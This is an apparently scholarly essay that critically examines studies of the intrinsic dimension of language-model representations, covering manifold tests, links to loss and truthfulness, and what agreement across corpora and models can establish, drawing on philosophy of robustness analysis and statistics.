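| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that none of the four embeddings is a single manifold, partly because the dimension varies so much between tokens. In GPT2, the dimension at short distances was 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter. Llemma's figures are doubtful, though, because its lower quartile, median and upper quartile all equal the number of coordinates, 4,096, which suggests that the estimates hit a ceiling.

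The rejections at individual tokens are also hard to assess. At a threshold of 0.001, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections among 50,257 tokens and 32 among 32,016, close to the actual numbers. The paper describes its smallest p-values as accounting for multiple testing, but if that correction doesn't cover the whole vocabulary, many of the listed tokens could be false positives. Chance is a poorer explanation for the most extreme results. GPT2's smallest p-value is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and chance would produce a value that low in only about one of every 700 sets of 50,257 tests.

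Robinson and colleagues say that Llemma and Mistral have identical sets of tokens, yet no ordinary word appears on both models' lists of rejections. They attribute the difference to training, but two lists made up mostly of false alarms would also differ. They also suggest that words with several meanings, such as "monitor", cause some of the irregularities. If that were the whole explanation, "monitor" should have been irregular in both models, but it was only on Mistral's list. Repeating the test on several training runs of one model would help to distinguish real irregularities from chance.

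Robinson and colleagues also argue that adding more context can't permanently remove the irregularities. Their proof uses a lemma that if X is a manifold and the product of X and Y is a manifold, then Y must be one too. This isn't true in general. In 1959, R. H. Bing described a space that isn't a manifold but whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. Such spaces are unusual, so the conclusion may still hold for token embeddings, but it needs a different proof. They also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens get less stable answers, but no experiment supports this yet.

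The approach of Robinson and colleagues also conflicts with the zero-dimension result. Schulte and Rügamer treat the tokens as the entire space, and a finite set of separate points is strictly a manifold of dimension zero. Robinson and colleagues treat the tokens as a sample from a larger space, as their question requires. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) applies their method to the token embeddings of a model trained on a game.

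Another response, *Curved Inference* (2025), notes that the test covers only the fixed vectors that tokens have before the model processes any context, and that the irregularities may or may not persist in later layers. The finding is therefore directly relevant to dimension estimates for embedding tables, such as those Quemy examined, but only indirectly relevant to layer profiles.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) no longer assumes a single global manifold, only that each small neighbourhood is close to a manifold. Robinson and colleagues' test examines neighbourhoods, so its results also count against this weaker assumption, but only for about one token in a thousand. Variation in dimension between tokens is a bigger problem for estimating the dimension of a whole embedding table, because a single estimate averages over very different neighbourhoods.

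## Whether dimension predicts performance or truthfulness in every model

Researchers also use intrinsic dimension to predict how well a model performs or whether its answer is true. Such a relation may not hold in another model, even if the dimension estimates are repeatable. The three studies below report different directions for it.

| Study | What each data point is | Point cloud and layer | Relation |
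|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One model on one corpus | Last tokens of many sequences, at the layer with the highest estimate | Higher dimension, better prediction |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | One prompt | All the tokens of that prompt, at every layer | Higher dimension, worse prediction |
| *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* | One model on one set of questions | Last tokens of the questions, at the last layer | Lower dimension, higher accuracy in Llama models; mixed elsewhere |

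### Fifteen points from five models

The first two studies measure prediction by surprisal, also called loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. Lower is better. Cheng and colleagues calculated surprisal for each of their five models on three corpora. Its rank correlation with the highest dimension at any layer was −0.46 (p = 0.09), which they call a marginal tendency. Its correlation with the depth at which the peak begins was 0.65 (p = 0.01). They conclude that better models have higher and earlier peaks.

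Those p-values are about what the standard calculation gives for 15 independent points. But each model supplies three of the points, and its peak begins at nearly the same layer on every corpus. Anything peculiar to a model, such as its training data, affects all three of its points. The evidence about where the peak begins is therefore closer to five independent observations than to 15. With five, the possible rank correlations nearest to 0.65 are 0.6 and 0.7, which have p-values of 0.35 and 0.23. Only a perfect rank correlation would give a p-value below 0.05.

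One unusual model could produce the whole correlation. Suppose four models' peaks all begin at the same depth, while the fifth model's peak begins later and that model has the three highest surprisals of the 15. The rank correlation would be 0.69, even though the other four models show no relation. The real data are close to this case, because OPT's peak begins much later than the other four models' peaks.

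The correlation with the height of the peak could also come from differences between the corpora. Every model had lower estimates on BookCorpus. If the models also predicted its lower-case novels less accurately, the 15 points would show a negative correlation even if a higher peak didn't make a model any better. Ranking the five models separately on each corpus would remove this effect.

Surprisal per token also depends on the tokeniser. Llama-3's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries and Mistral's has 32,000, so Llama-3 tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Each of these is harder to predict, which can make Llama-3 look worse than Mistral. Surprisal per character would be a fairer comparison.

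### Harder texts and better models

Viswanathan and colleagues compared prompts within a single model. At each layer, they correlated the logarithm of a prompt's dimension with the model's loss on that prompt. The correlation was positive in Llama, Mistral and Pythia, meaning that prompts a model predicted badly tended to have a higher dimension. It was particularly high around the peak in dimension.

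Even if the point clouds were the same, this wouldn't necessarily contradict the result from the 15 pairs. In the invented figures below, each cell gives a dimension followed by a loss.

| Text | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10, loss 2.0 | 14, loss 1.6 |
| Medium | 12, loss 2.5 | 16, loss 2.1 |
| Hard | 14, loss 3.0 | 18, loss 2.6 |

Within each model, texts that are harder to predict have higher dimensions. But model Q predicts every text better than model P does, and its dimensions are higher. A dimension of 14 corresponds to the worst-predicted text in model P and the best-predicted text in model Q, so the dimension alone can't show how well a model predicts.

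Viswanathan and colleagues explain the correlation at Llama's last layer in three steps. First, a linear map turns the layer's vectors into logits, the scores from which the model calculates its next-token probabilities, so the vectors and logits should have similar intrinsic dimensions. The logarithms of the two dimensions had a correlation of 0.96. Second, the logits' dimension is related to the entropy of the predictions, which measures how uncertain they are. Third, the average entropy over a long text is close to the average loss.

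The middle step is the weakest. Viswanathan and colleagues support it with a simplified case in which only D tokens are possible and every set of probabilities for them is equally likely. The average entropy is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D − 1

which is about log D − 0.42 for large D. In this case, D sets both the number of options at each position and the number of directions in which the predictions vary. In a real text, these can differ. A model might be nearly certain at every position but predict a different word each time. In Llama, the correlation between the logarithm of the logits' dimension and the entropy was 0.43, so one accounts for only about 18% of the variance in the other.

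Repetition may explain part of the correlation in the early layers. A prompt that repeats words is easy to predict, and its token vectors lie close together. Comparing prompts with equally varied vocabularies would show how much of the correlation remains.

The team also measured how dimension correlates with the entropy of a model's predictions partway through its layers. They obtained these predictions with a tuned lens, a small trained probe that turns one layer's vectors into next-token probabilities. The correlation was above 0.5 from the early layers onwards in the GPT-2 models and from the middle layers in Pythia. In Llama and OPT, it wasn't positive until the late layers, and in Llama it was about −0.5 around layer 20. Testing only GPT-2 and Pythia could easily have made the positive correlation look like a general rule. The reason for Llama's negative correlation is still unknown.

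### Separating correct answers from incorrect ones

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, estimate a separate dimension for each answer a model gives. They expect true answers to have lower dimensions because such answers are closer to natural human language. They suggest that a false answer mixes a human-written prompt with text that follows the model's own, more complex patterns.

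Llama-2 answered 2,000 questions from each of four data sets. For TriviaQA and HotpotQA it had to answer from its training, while for CoQA and TydiQA it was given a passage first. For each answer, the method takes the last token's vector, finds its 500 nearest neighbours among the vectors for the same data set, and applies the Levina–Bickel formula at that one point. A refined version repeats this with several neighbourhood sizes and extrapolates to size zero, to correct for uneven density.

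Yin and colleagues choose the layer without using the correct answers. They add up the estimates for all the answers at each layer, find the layer with the highest total, and use the next one. They chose this rule after seeing that detection worked best a layer or two after the peak in dimension, so it needs testing on other models. They mention seeing something similar in preliminary tests with the original Llama and OPT.

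The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a random correct answer has a lower dimension than a random incorrect one. The comparison method, semantic entropy, samples ten answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ.

| Data set | 7B: dimension | 7B: semantic entropy | 13B: dimension | 13B: semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.767 | 0.690 | 0.772 | 0.758 |
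| TydiQA | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.759 | 0.740 |
| TriviaQA | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.775 | 0.736 |
| HotpotQA | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.749 | 0.708 |
| TriviaQA, five examples in the prompt | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.786 |
| HotpotQA, five examples in the prompt | 0.729 | 0.728 | 0.769 | 0.781 |

The direction is the same in all 12 tests, which is good evidence that the relation holds across question sets for these two closely related models. The advantage over semantic entropy is less stable. Without examples in the prompt, it averages 0.05 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger one. With five examples, the differences are about 0.01 or less, which sampling error could explain.

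Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, using the ROUGE-L score with a cut-off of 0.5. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the usual version of the score is 0.29, so a true answer counts as incorrect. Some of the apparent link between dimension and truthfulness may therefore be a link between dimension and short, conventional answers. Having people judge the answers would test this.

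The neighbourhoods are also large, since 500 neighbours are a quarter of each data set. A high estimate may only mean that an answer is unusual. If all the answers lay on a flat sheet, and one was so far from the rest that its 500 nearest neighbours were at distances spread evenly between 9 and 10, the formula would give that answer a dimension of about 19, although the sheet has only two. Measuring how far an answer is from the others might then detect errors just as well.

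Yin and colleagues report that the neighbours can even come from a different data set. This makes the method more practical, because a user doesn't need thousands of similar questions. But neither this result nor the similar AUCs on the four data sets show whether one cut-off separates true from false answers everywhere.

The sign of the relation isn't the same for every way of measuring dimension. Du and Tanaka-Ishii, who used next-word probabilities, linked hallucination to a low dimension in their encyclopaedia example. Yin and colleagues found that human answers had lower dimensions than untruthful model answers, whereas Tulchinskii and colleagues found that human texts had higher dimensions than machine-written ones. These studies used different point clouds, so each result needs testing with the kind of cloud that produced it.

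### Fine-tuning and examples in the prompt

Yin and colleagues also reported that dimension rises with performance as a model is fine-tuned on question answering, which would make it useful for choosing which saved version to keep. Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern on eight data sets with Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B, and generally didn't find it. Sometimes accuracy on new questions rose sharply while dimension fell. Their method differed from Yin and colleagues' because they used TwoNN and tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. They didn't try to detect false answers, so their study doesn't test the truthfulness result.

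They then used four models to compare fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with putting a few examples in the prompt. They estimated the dimension of the last-token vectors for 5,000 questions per data set and averaged it over all layers. The table gives the average change in dimension, along with accuracy on two of the eight data sets.

| Method | Change in dimension | Accuracy, SST-2 (film reviews) | Accuracy, MMLU (exam questions) |
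|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | – | 69% | 45% |
| Five examples in the prompt | +13 | 81% | 52% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | +13 | 83% | 53% |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | +0.6 | 94% | 54% |

Fine-tuning and adding examples to the prompt both improved accuracy, but only the examples raised the dimension much. Comparing prompts with no examples and five examples would therefore link higher dimension to better performance, while comparing ten examples with fine-tuning would link it to worse performance. Janapati and Ji note that an earlier study of MMLU instead found higher dimensions after fine-tuning than with examples in the prompt.

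Within one method, they suggest using the peak in dimension to decide when to stop adding examples. In five of six experiments, accuracy was at or near its highest at that point. This test is fairly easy to pass because accuracy usually levelled off, so stopping at many other points would also have given close to the best accuracy.

### Checking the link with accuracy in Llama models

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* found that adding examples to the prompt lowered the dimension across its 28 models. This conflicts with Janapati and Ji's result, but the difference may come from which layer was measured. The 28-model study reports only the last layer, and it measures what that layer's final step adds to the model's running total rather than the total itself. Examples could raise the dimension in the middle layers and still lower it in the last one.

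The study used multiple-choice questions about grammar, news topics, film reviews, cause and effect, and academic subjects. Its four estimators (two versions of Levina–Bickel, TwoNN, and GRIDE with the 20th and 40th neighbours) gave similar layer-by-layer profiles. The dimension estimates were therefore fairly repeatable, but their relation to accuracy was inconsistent.

The table shows the rank correlation between last-layer dimension and accuracy. The third column gives the correlation recalculated from the published values without Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column covers every model in the study that did better than guessing.

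| Questions | Six Llama models | Without Llama-3-8B-Instruct | All models better than guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | −0.94 | −0.90 | −0.66 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | −0.77 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| AG News (topics) | −0.77 | −0.60 | −0.12 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | −0.54 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| MMLU, other subjects | −0.41 | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| MMLU, science and technology | −0.37 | 0.10 | −0.21 |
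| MMLU, humanities | −0.26 | 0.30 | −0.29 |
| MMLU, social sciences | −0.14 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Every value in the Llama column is negative, but the same six models produced all eight values, and one of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had both the lowest dimension and the highest accuracy on all eight sets of questions. Without it, the correlation is positive on all four groups of MMLU subjects. With six models, a correlation needs to be at least 0.89 in size to reach a p-value of 0.05, and only the SST-2 correlation is that large.

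According to the study, the correlation disappears when all the models that beat guessing are included. This is a fair description of the results on every dataset except the two sets of film reviews and COLD, a second set of cause-and-effect questions, where the correlation was −0.71. On the social science questions, for example, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had similar accuracy (68% and 70%) but different dimensions (22.9 and 13.6).

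Models differ in size, training data and design, and any of these could affect both dimension and accuracy. A simple check for such confounding is to compare each Llama model with its instruction-tuned version. The two share a design and their original training, so those can't explain a difference between them. If confounding doesn't explain the link between lower dimension and better performance, the version with the lower dimension should usually be more accurate.

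| Pair | Sets of questions on which the lower-dimensional version was more accurate |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 3 of 8 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 5 of 8 |
| Llama-3-8B and its instruct version | 8 of 8 |

The relation holds in every case for the Llama-3 pair, but no more often than chance for the two Llama-2 pairs combined. Tuning raised the dimension of Llama-2-7B on all eight sets and improved its accuracy on five of them, including all four groups of MMLU subjects.

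## What agreement between corpora and models can establish

Researchers who get the same result on two corpora usually rely on a short argument:

1. If the result were an artefact of the first corpus, it would change on the second.
2. It doesn't change.
3. So it isn't an artefact of the first corpus.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Premise 1 is false if both corpora share the peculiarity that produced the result. The Pile includes Wikipedia articles, for example, so WikiText isn't an entirely new source. Premise 2 is doubtful if the comparison was too imprecise to detect a change.

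Even if both premises are true, anything that stayed the same across the comparisons could still explain the agreement, including the estimator, the sample size, the prompt length and any training text the models shared. For example, the estimator WODCap gave the same value for eight different benchmark shapes, probably because it had reached the highest value it could return.

### Independent lies and shared ones

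The best-known defence of this kind of argument is Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model contains false simplifications, so a result may come from those rather than from the biology. Levins proposed building several models that share one biological assumption but have different, independent simplifications. If they all gave the same result, it probably didn't depend on the details of any one model.

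Levins also described two models that agreed because they shared an unintended assumption. Both implied that a species with a higher growth rate has a smaller average population. But both also assumed that a high growth rate makes an overcrowded population crash faster. Adding a term for outside predators to the simpler model could reverse the result.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explains why independence matters. Suppose each of three methods has a 20% chance of giving a wrong answer. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%, if their errors are independent, but 20% if they always fail together.

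His example of failed independence is a set of 12 models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help whole groups. Almost all the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter. But the biologist Michael Wade's experiments on flour beetles showed that it could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions that each weakened group selection, and every model contained at least three of them.

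### Whether agreement is evidence at all

In 1993, Orzack and Sober objected to Levins's method, which he had proposed for models that everyone knows to be partly false. As Weisberg (2005) explains in *Robustness Analysis*, they argued that if at least one of the models is true, anything all the models imply must be true. But if all the models are false, or nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement guarantees nothing.

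Levins (1993) argued in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that each model combines a common core with a variable part. If the core implies a result when combined with any of the variable parts, and those parts cover all the possibilities, then the core alone implies the result. Agreement helps to show which assumptions a result depends on, but evidence that the core is true has to come from observation. Weisberg therefore claims only that, other things being equal, the result will follow if the common structure is present.

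Dimension estimates are measurements, so Orzack and Sober's complaint about confirmation without data doesn't apply to them directly. But the common core in Levins's reply was the biology he wanted to understand, whereas the comparisons in a dimension study share both the networks' processing of text and the procedure for measuring it. Agreement between corpora can't show which of these produced the result.

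Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, makes a similar point about bathroom scales. Your weight explains the number on the display only if the scale is working. In the same way, a peak in the true dimension could explain a repeated peak in the estimates only if the estimator tracks that dimension. Schulte and Rügamer doubt that the estimators track it, and running the same estimator on more corpora can't resolve that doubt.

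Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, gives a more useful account of when a new source helps. He argues that it helps if it could have ruled out a rival explanation that the earlier sources had not ruled out. The sources needn't be independent or even very different.

Schupbach's main example is the jittering of tiny particles in water, which Robert Brown saw in pollen in 1827. Brown first suspected that the pollen's unusual shape was the cause, but pollen from other plants moved too. He then ruled out a vital force in living matter by testing inorganic materials, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Each experiment changed the feature that a particular rival explanation depended on and kept most other things the same. Schupbach shows that the support gained depends on how plausible the rival was beforehand and how well it fitted the earlier results, so eliminating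 an implausible rival adds little.

This method can rule out only the rival explanations that someone has thought of. UC Irvine's *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026) notes that unforeseen alternatives have undone influential arguments of this kind. A researcher could easily miss an alternative such as the untrained padding rows that inflated the dimension of Pythia's embedding tables.

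### How much an agreement should change the odds

Schupbach's condition has a simple numerical form. The odds on a claim after a test are the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

P(test result, if the claim is true) / P(test result, if the rival is true)

Suppose the claim is that language models expand their representations in the middle layers, and the rival explanation is that the peak in estimated intrinsic dimension is an artefact of one estimator's sensitivity to how evenly the points are spaced. The probabilities below are invented.

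| Test result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the peak is an artefact | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak on a new corpus, same estimator | 0.9 | 0.9 | × 1 |
| Peak with an estimator that ignores spacing | 0.9 | 0.2 | × 4.5 |
| No peak with an estimator that ignores spacing | 0.1 | 0.8 | ÷ 8 |

If the odds start even, finding the peak on one new corpus, or on 50, leaves them even. Finding it with the different estimator raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. This result counts as support because not finding the peak would have lowered the probability to 11%.

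Researchers can estimate some of these probabilities instead of guessing them. For the 0.2, they could generate artificial layers with the same true dimension but different spacing, run the new estimator on them many times, and count how often it produces a peak.

A second agreement of the same kind is usually weaker evidence than the first. Suppose a third estimator also gives a peak. If the peak is an artefact that affected the second estimator too, it may well affect the third, perhaps with probability 0.8. If the probability of a peak under the claim is still 0.9, the third estimator multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by only about 1.1. The second and third estimators together multiply the odds by about 5, whereas treating them as independent would give about 20.

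### Counting sources that share their errors

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much independent evidence a group of similar sources provides. Suppose n sources estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance s², and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

s² (1 + (n − 1) r) / n

The average of m independent sources would have an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

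m = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Five models whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent models (5/4.2). Adding more models with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number of independent models can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. Two models with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 1.7, so they provide more evidence than a hundred models with a correlation of 0.8.

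The same formula applies when each model supplies several results, as in Cheng and colleagues' study, where five models supplied three each. If the errors within each model were correlated at 0.8, its three results would be equivalent to about 1.15 independent results, and all 15 to about 5.8. Any similarity between the models would reduce this further.

The r in this formula is the correlation between errors, not between estimates. Two Qwen models' estimates for encyclopaedia articles correlate closely, which might mean that both sets of estimates are accurate or that both contain the same errors. Data with a known dimension could distinguish between these possibilities, because the errors can be calculated.

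Sources of evidence can differ without being independent. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that using different materials, assumptions or theories isn't enough to justify a conclusion based on agreement. Two image classifiers may have very different designs but share errors because both learned from ImageNet.

### Reliability and validity

Agreement between corpora and models is mostly evidence that a measure is reliable, meaning that repeating it gives much the same result. A measure can be reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what its users say it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high is reliable, but it doesn't give your true weight.

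Reliability is necessary because random error limits how strongly a measure can correlate with anything else. If 64% of the variance in a set of estimates is repeatable and the rest is random error, their correlation with the true dimension can't exceed √0.64, or 0.8. But even perfectly repeatable estimates could have zero correlation with the true dimension.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter test, in which researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree. They should also agree more closely than measurements of different traits by the same method. Otherwise, the results may reflect the method more than the trait. Wimsatt interprets the group-selection models as failing the second requirement.

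Von Neumann entropy, the measure of spread that tracked the intrinsic-dimension estimates in Schulte and Rügamer's study, would be a good second trait to pair with intrinsic dimension. The two methods could be two language models. The table gives invented correlations across 200 texts from two imaginary studies.

| What the study compares | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension in model P and dimension in model Q | 0.85 | 0.85 |
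| Dimension and entropy, both in model P | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Dimension in model P and entropy in model Q | 0.83 | 0.25 |

The two models' dimension estimates agree equally well in both studies, so a paper that reported only the first row would make the studies look identical. But in Study 1, dimension in model P follows entropy in the same model more closely than it follows dimension in model Q, so the estimator may be measuring little beyond the spread of variance. Study 2 gives much better evidence that dimension is a separate property.

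### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show agreement

Premise 2 of the opening argument was that the result doesn't change. Researchers often support such a premise by finding no statistically significant difference. But a small or noisy study may miss a large difference, so by this standard the least precise studies would find the most agreement.

Unlike an ordinary test of difference, an equivalence test takes as its null hypothesis that the sources differ by a meaningful amount. The researcher first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would be unimportant for the purpose, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below minus the margin. At the 5% level, the sources count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their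 difference lies entirely between these two limits.

The margin should come from the intended use. For detecting machine-written text, the average gap between human and machine writing was about 1.5, so a difference of up to 0.5 between two corpora of human text might be tolerable. Here are three invented comparisons using that margin:

| Difference in average dimension | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 0.5? |
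|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.2 | No | Not shown |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | No | Yes |

The first comparison is compatible with a difference large enough to ruin a detector, even though the difference is not significant in an ordinary test. In the second, the difference is real but too small to matter. Researchers need to fix the margin before seeing the data, because any two corpora will pass if the margin is wide enough.

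About 100 independent texts from each corpus would be enough for an 80% chance of passing, if estimates for single texts have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the two corpora have the same true average. For a claim about profile, the margin could be a distance between peaks, such as a tenth of the network's depth. For a claim about ordering, researchers could set a minimum rank correlation.

### Dividing the variation among its sources

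An equivalence test compares two sources at a time. To measure how much corpora, models, texts and random seeds each affect the estimates, researchers can vary all four and split the variance in the estimates among them. A random seed sets the random parts of training, such as a model's starting weights, so two seeds give two training runs of the same model. The invented estimates below cover two texts from each of two corpora, measured with two runs of each of two models.

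| Text | Model P, seed 1 | Model P, seed 2 | Model Q, seed 1 | Model Q, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A, text 1 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Corpus A, text 2 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Corpus B, text 1 | 14 | 16 | 22 | 24 |
| Corpus B, text 2 | 18 | 20 | 26 | 28 |

The 16 numbers have an average of 20 and a variance of 16. Model P averages 17 and model Q averages 23, each 3 away from the overall average, so the choice of model contributes 3², or 9, to the variance. The corpora average 19 and 21, so the choice of corpus contributes 1. Each text is 2 away from its corpus's average, which contributes 4, and each seed is 1 away from its model's average, which contributes 1.

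| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 56% |
| Text within a corpus | 4 | 25% |
| Corpus | 1 | 6% |
| Seed | 1 | 6% |
| Interaction of corpus and model | 1 | 6% |

The interaction between corpus and model is the part of the corpus difference that depends on the model. Estimates from model P average 17 on both corpora, while estimates from model Q average 21 on corpus A and 25 on corpus B. A researcher who used only model P would report that the average estimates for the two corpora agree.

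These shares describe only the 16 numbers in the table. Conclusions about corpora in general would require many more than two corpora, and some of the apparent corpus effect may come from the choice of texts. With two texts per corpus, the difference of 2 between the corpus averages has a standard error of about 2.8 from text sampling alone. Standard software for mixed-effects models can account for this sampling variation if the study includes enough corpora, models, texts and seeds.

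Different claims require different parts of the variance to be small. A fixed threshold works across models and corpora only if both have small effects on the estimates. A ranking of texts can stay the same even when the model effect is large, because adding 6 to every estimate doesn't change the order, but a large interaction between text and model would change it.

### When a repeated pattern is enough

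A researcher might reply that all this is too demanding for exploratory work, which needs only a recurring qualitative pattern. Levins would have had some sympathy, since he preferred to give up precision for realism and generality, and said his real interest was in qualitative results. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, also stress that the practice has several roles, and that failing to establish robustness can be valuable. If a pattern disappears in one model, for instance, researchers have a clue about what causes the pattern.

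Even a qualitative pattern needs a definition strict enough that a profile could easily fail it. Suppose a profile counts as having a peak whenever its highest estimate falls somewhere other than the first or last layer. If the estimates for 32 layers were in random order, 94% of profiles would pass.

A stricter definition might require the highest estimate to fall in the middle half of the network. If each of 15 profiles independently had an even chance of passing, the probability that all 15 would pass is 1 in 32,768. If the three corpora always gave the same result for a given model, only five profiles would be independent, and the probability would be 1 in 32. If an artefact of the estimator put the peak there in every network, 15 passes would be unsurprising.

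A pattern that repeats across corpora and models supports a claim about what a particular procedure returns, such as that GRIDE's estimates for last-token vectors rise and then fall across layers in mid-sized language models processing ordinary English text. Researchers can use it to choose which layers to examine with probes and other methods. It doesn't support a claim about the true dimension, the height of the peak or a threshold for classifying texts. To test a stronger claim, researchers could use the pattern to predict where the peak will fall in a model family that nobody has measured, and publish the prediction before running the estimator.
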